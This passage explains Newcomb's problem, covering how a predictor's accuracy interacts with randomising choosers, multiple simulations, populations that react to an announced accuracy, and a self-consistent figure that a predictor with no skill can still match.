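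But someone who has decided on a probability of 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one box. Her box is full. The predictor is certain to be right if her random draw tells her to take one box, and certain to be wrong if it tells her to take both. This violates condition (k), which requires the accuracy to be 0.8 for either choice given everything she knows. Neal considers replacing it with a weaker condition, that her overall probability of a correct forecast is still 0.8. That holds here, because

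0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Under the weaker condition, the figure is still true of her, but she can't use it in the evidential calculation. For her, r1 is 1, r2 is 0 and J is 0, so once she knows her x, under evidential decision theory she should ignore the draw and take both boxes. But if she was always going to ignore the draw, her x was never 0.8, and the predictor would have put her in the other group or in neither.

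In this population too, accuracy and J depend on how the predictor uses its knowledge. If, with the same knowledge, it drew each prediction at random using that person's probabilities instead of forecasting the likelier choice, it would be right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. J for someone who doesn't know her own group would fall from 0.6 to 0.36.

Neal thinks most discussions can ignore all this, because the usual arguments lead people to prefer one box or to prefer both, and even someone who is indifferent can just pick. He makes an exception for a predictor that relies on several unreliable simulations.

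### Predictors that sample more than once

In the comments on *How to formalize predictors*, its author adds that a predictor could sample repeatedly, which would tell it nearly as much as learning x. Randomising can then pay. If the predictor draws three samples and goes with the majority, the box is full when at least two of them come out as "one box":

P(full) = 3x²(1 − x) + x³

expected payoff = P(full) × $1,000,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000

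Raising x by a small amount increases P(full) at a rate of 6x(1 − x) and costs you $1,000 times the increase in x. The payoff is highest where the two effects balance:

6x(1 − x) × $1,000,000 = $1,000

The relevant solution is x ≈ 0.99983. A person who takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times can expect $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than someone who always takes one. Starting from x = 1, adding a small chance of taking both boxes costs almost nothing, because the forecast changes only if at least two of the three samples show the person taking both.

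The gain grows with the number of samples. In the table, everyone uses the x that is best for them, and the last column shows how often the predictor is then right.

| Samples | Best x | Expected payoff | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | 99.98% |
| 5 | 0.994 | $1,000,003.87 | 99.4% |
| 101 | 0.703 | $1,000,287 | 70.3% |

With more samples, the predictor estimates x better, but its accuracy falls because people can take both boxes more often without changing the majority. As the number of samples increases, the best x and the accuracy both approach one half. A record of 70% therefore doesn't show that the predictor was poor at reading people.

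These calculations compare plans on the assumption that the samples reflect whichever plan you adopt. A causal decision theorist who is sure that the samples are in the past would take both boxes against every predictor in the table.

Neal shows that she may come to a different conclusion if the samples are conscious simulations of her. With three simulations and one real chooser, she gives herself a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being simulated. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2x(1 − x), and in that case taking one box gains the real chooser $1,000,000. So the causal gain from one-boxing is

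¾ × 2x(1 − x) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at the same x of about 0.99983, so she has no reason to regret the draw there, whichever way it goes. The solution is also stable. If she considered a slightly higher x, taking both boxes would look better and she would want to lower x again, while a slightly lower x would make her want to raise it. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, because her evidence about the other versions of her is the x she has settled on, and the result of her own draw adds nothing to it.

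Neal acknowledges that eight cents is not much, but he uses the example to challenge one common argument for taking one box, which assumes that you and your simulations are in effect one person who must always choose alike. If that were true, nobody could gain by randomising. The extra money comes from occasions when the real chooser takes both boxes and most of her simulations don't. The gain is larger when the prizes are closer in value. If the large prize is $10,000, the best x is about 0.983 and the gain is about $8.43. Neal's result covers only people who randomise on purpose. He doesn't try to say what you should do if the simulations differ because some get distracted while thinking about decision theory.

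### People who reason from the figure

A predictor's record can also change because people know about it. The Less Wrong commenter argued that a predictor couldn't be 90% accurate if people consistently beat it, but it could be if only a tenth of them did. The commenter partly allowed for this, saying that you could win if other people didn't use the same reasoning, but that this was of little use unless you knew they didn't.

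The argument is stronger as a warning about the future. A record describes people who have already chosen, perhaps before anyone had thought of a way to beat the predictor. If the method then spreads from 10% of people to 30%, and the predictor is still right about everyone else, its accuracy drops from 90% to 70%. Anyone who relies on the old figure is assuming that people haven't changed how they choose in response to it.

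Pollock's genetic test, which reveals what is in the box, could have the same effect. Neal stipulates that the chance to take the test must be rare and come after the forecast, because it would otherwise compromise the predictor's data. Suppose people are split evenly between the gene's two variants and the predictor bases its forecast on the variant. If everyone took the test and then took both boxes, as evidential and causal decision theory both recommend once you know the result, the predictor would be right only about people with the two-box variant, and its accuracy would fall to 50%.

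A commenter on Aaronson's post raised a similar problem about its argument for one-boxing, which is that you might be the predictor's simulation. If this solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether you knew it and accepted it. It would then fill nearly every box, and the commenter concluded that taking both would obviously be best. The shortcut is plausible, since one question might then replace a detailed simulation. But if everyone who accepts the solution takes both boxes, a predictor that fills their boxes is wrong every time and has every reason to change its method. Only a few people can profit from the shortcut before that happens.

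### Finding a figure that stays true

If people respond to the announced accuracy, the predictor needs a figure that is still correct after they have heard it. Neal describes how a predictor that sorts people into categories could look for one. Asking people what they would do is no use, because answers to hypothetical questions often differ from what people do when the money is real. He therefore has the predictor deceive them:

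1. Choose a trial accuracy R. Convince a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with that accuracy, for example by bribing others to say that the predictor was right about them.
2. Observe how many people in each category take one box.
3. Work out whether forecasts based on those categories could in fact be right with probability R for each choice.
4. If they couldn't, start again with a new sample and a lower R.

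Once a suitable R is found, real play can begin. The predictor may have to show the first few players faked evidence, but their results then provide a genuine record for later players.

The search could fail. In Neal's example, people who are told that the accuracy is 0.7 behave so that the predictor can reach only 0.65. If the next group is told 0.65, the predictor can reach at most 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. No figure above 0.5005, where evidential and causal decision theory begin to conflict, would then stay true once people heard it. Neal grants that this is conceivable and that only an experiment could rule it out, but he thinks it unlikely. People who hear a lower figure may be more inclined to take both boxes, but he sees little reason why they should be harder to predict.

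The predictor needs only a figure that it can equal or exceed after announcing it, because it can make its forecasts worse on purpose. If people who hear 0.7 behave in a way that would allow an accuracy of 0.74 for each choice, the predictor can add randomness until it is right exactly 70% of the time.

How much people react is an empirical question too. Strict causal decision theorists would ignore the figure, and strict evidential decision theorists who assumed it held for each choice would change their choice only at 0.5005. A population of only these two groups would behave the same at every higher figure, so one trial would be enough. The later trials in Neal's procedure are needed for people who find more accurate predictors more persuasive.

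Shafir and Tversky's experiment shows why people's reaction to the figure matters. The rule they found afterwards correctly predicted the choices of roughly 70% of people, but those people had heard much higher figures. If they had heard "70%", they might have chosen differently, and the rule might have been more or less accurate.

### A true figure with no skill behind it

An announced figure can stay true even if the predictor has no skill. Suppose, as an invented example, that when people hear that the accuracy is R, a share R − 0.5 of them take one box. At 0.6 a tenth of them do, and at 0.9 it is 40%. The predictor always forecasts "two boxes", so it is right about everyone who takes both:

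actual accuracy = 1 − (R − 0.5) = 1.5 − R

The announcement is true if this equals R, which happens only at R = 0.75. A quarter of the people then take one box, and the predictor is right about the other three quarters. Every opaque box is empty and J is zero, yet the overall record matches the announced figure.

Announcing any other figure makes it false. If the predictor announces 90%, 40% of people take one box and it is right 60% of the time. If it then announces 60%, 10% of people take one box and it is right 90% of the time. A predictor that always announced its latest score would alternate between these two figures forever. It could find the accurate figure in one step by announcing the average of its last announcement and the resulting score. An announcement of R produces a score of 1.5 − R, so the average is always 0.75.

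Neal uses a search of this kind for his impersonal problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast about everybody. He notes that the search will succeed if the share of one-boxers changes continuously with the announced figure and isn't exactly one half when that figure is 0.5. The more common choice then has a share above 0.5 when the announced figure is 0.5, and at most 1 when the figure is 1, so the share and the figure must be equal somewhere in between.

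Continuity can fail if people attach special significance to a round number. Suppose nobody takes one box when the announced accuracy is below 90%, but 40% of people do when it is 90% or more. A predictor that always forecasts two boxes will then be right every time if it announces less than 90%, and 60% of the time if it announces 90% or more, so no figure it announces can be exactly true.

Announcing separate accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers would remove the false impression in the original example. The predictor would have to say that it was right about none of the one-boxers and all of the two-boxers, and an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes. If she heard only the true overall figure of 75%, and thought one-boxers and two-boxers equally likely to be the majority, she would think the opaque box had a 75% chance of being full if she took only that box and a 25%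 chance if she took both. Although the opaque box was always empty, she would then prefer taking only that box by $499,000.

In the invented example, r1 is zero for every announced figure above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 everyone takes both boxes, so r1 is undefined, and a perfect predictor would have the same record as the constant one. The first person to take only one box would get the million from the perfect predictor and nothing from the constant one, but she can't learn from the record which predictor she is facing.
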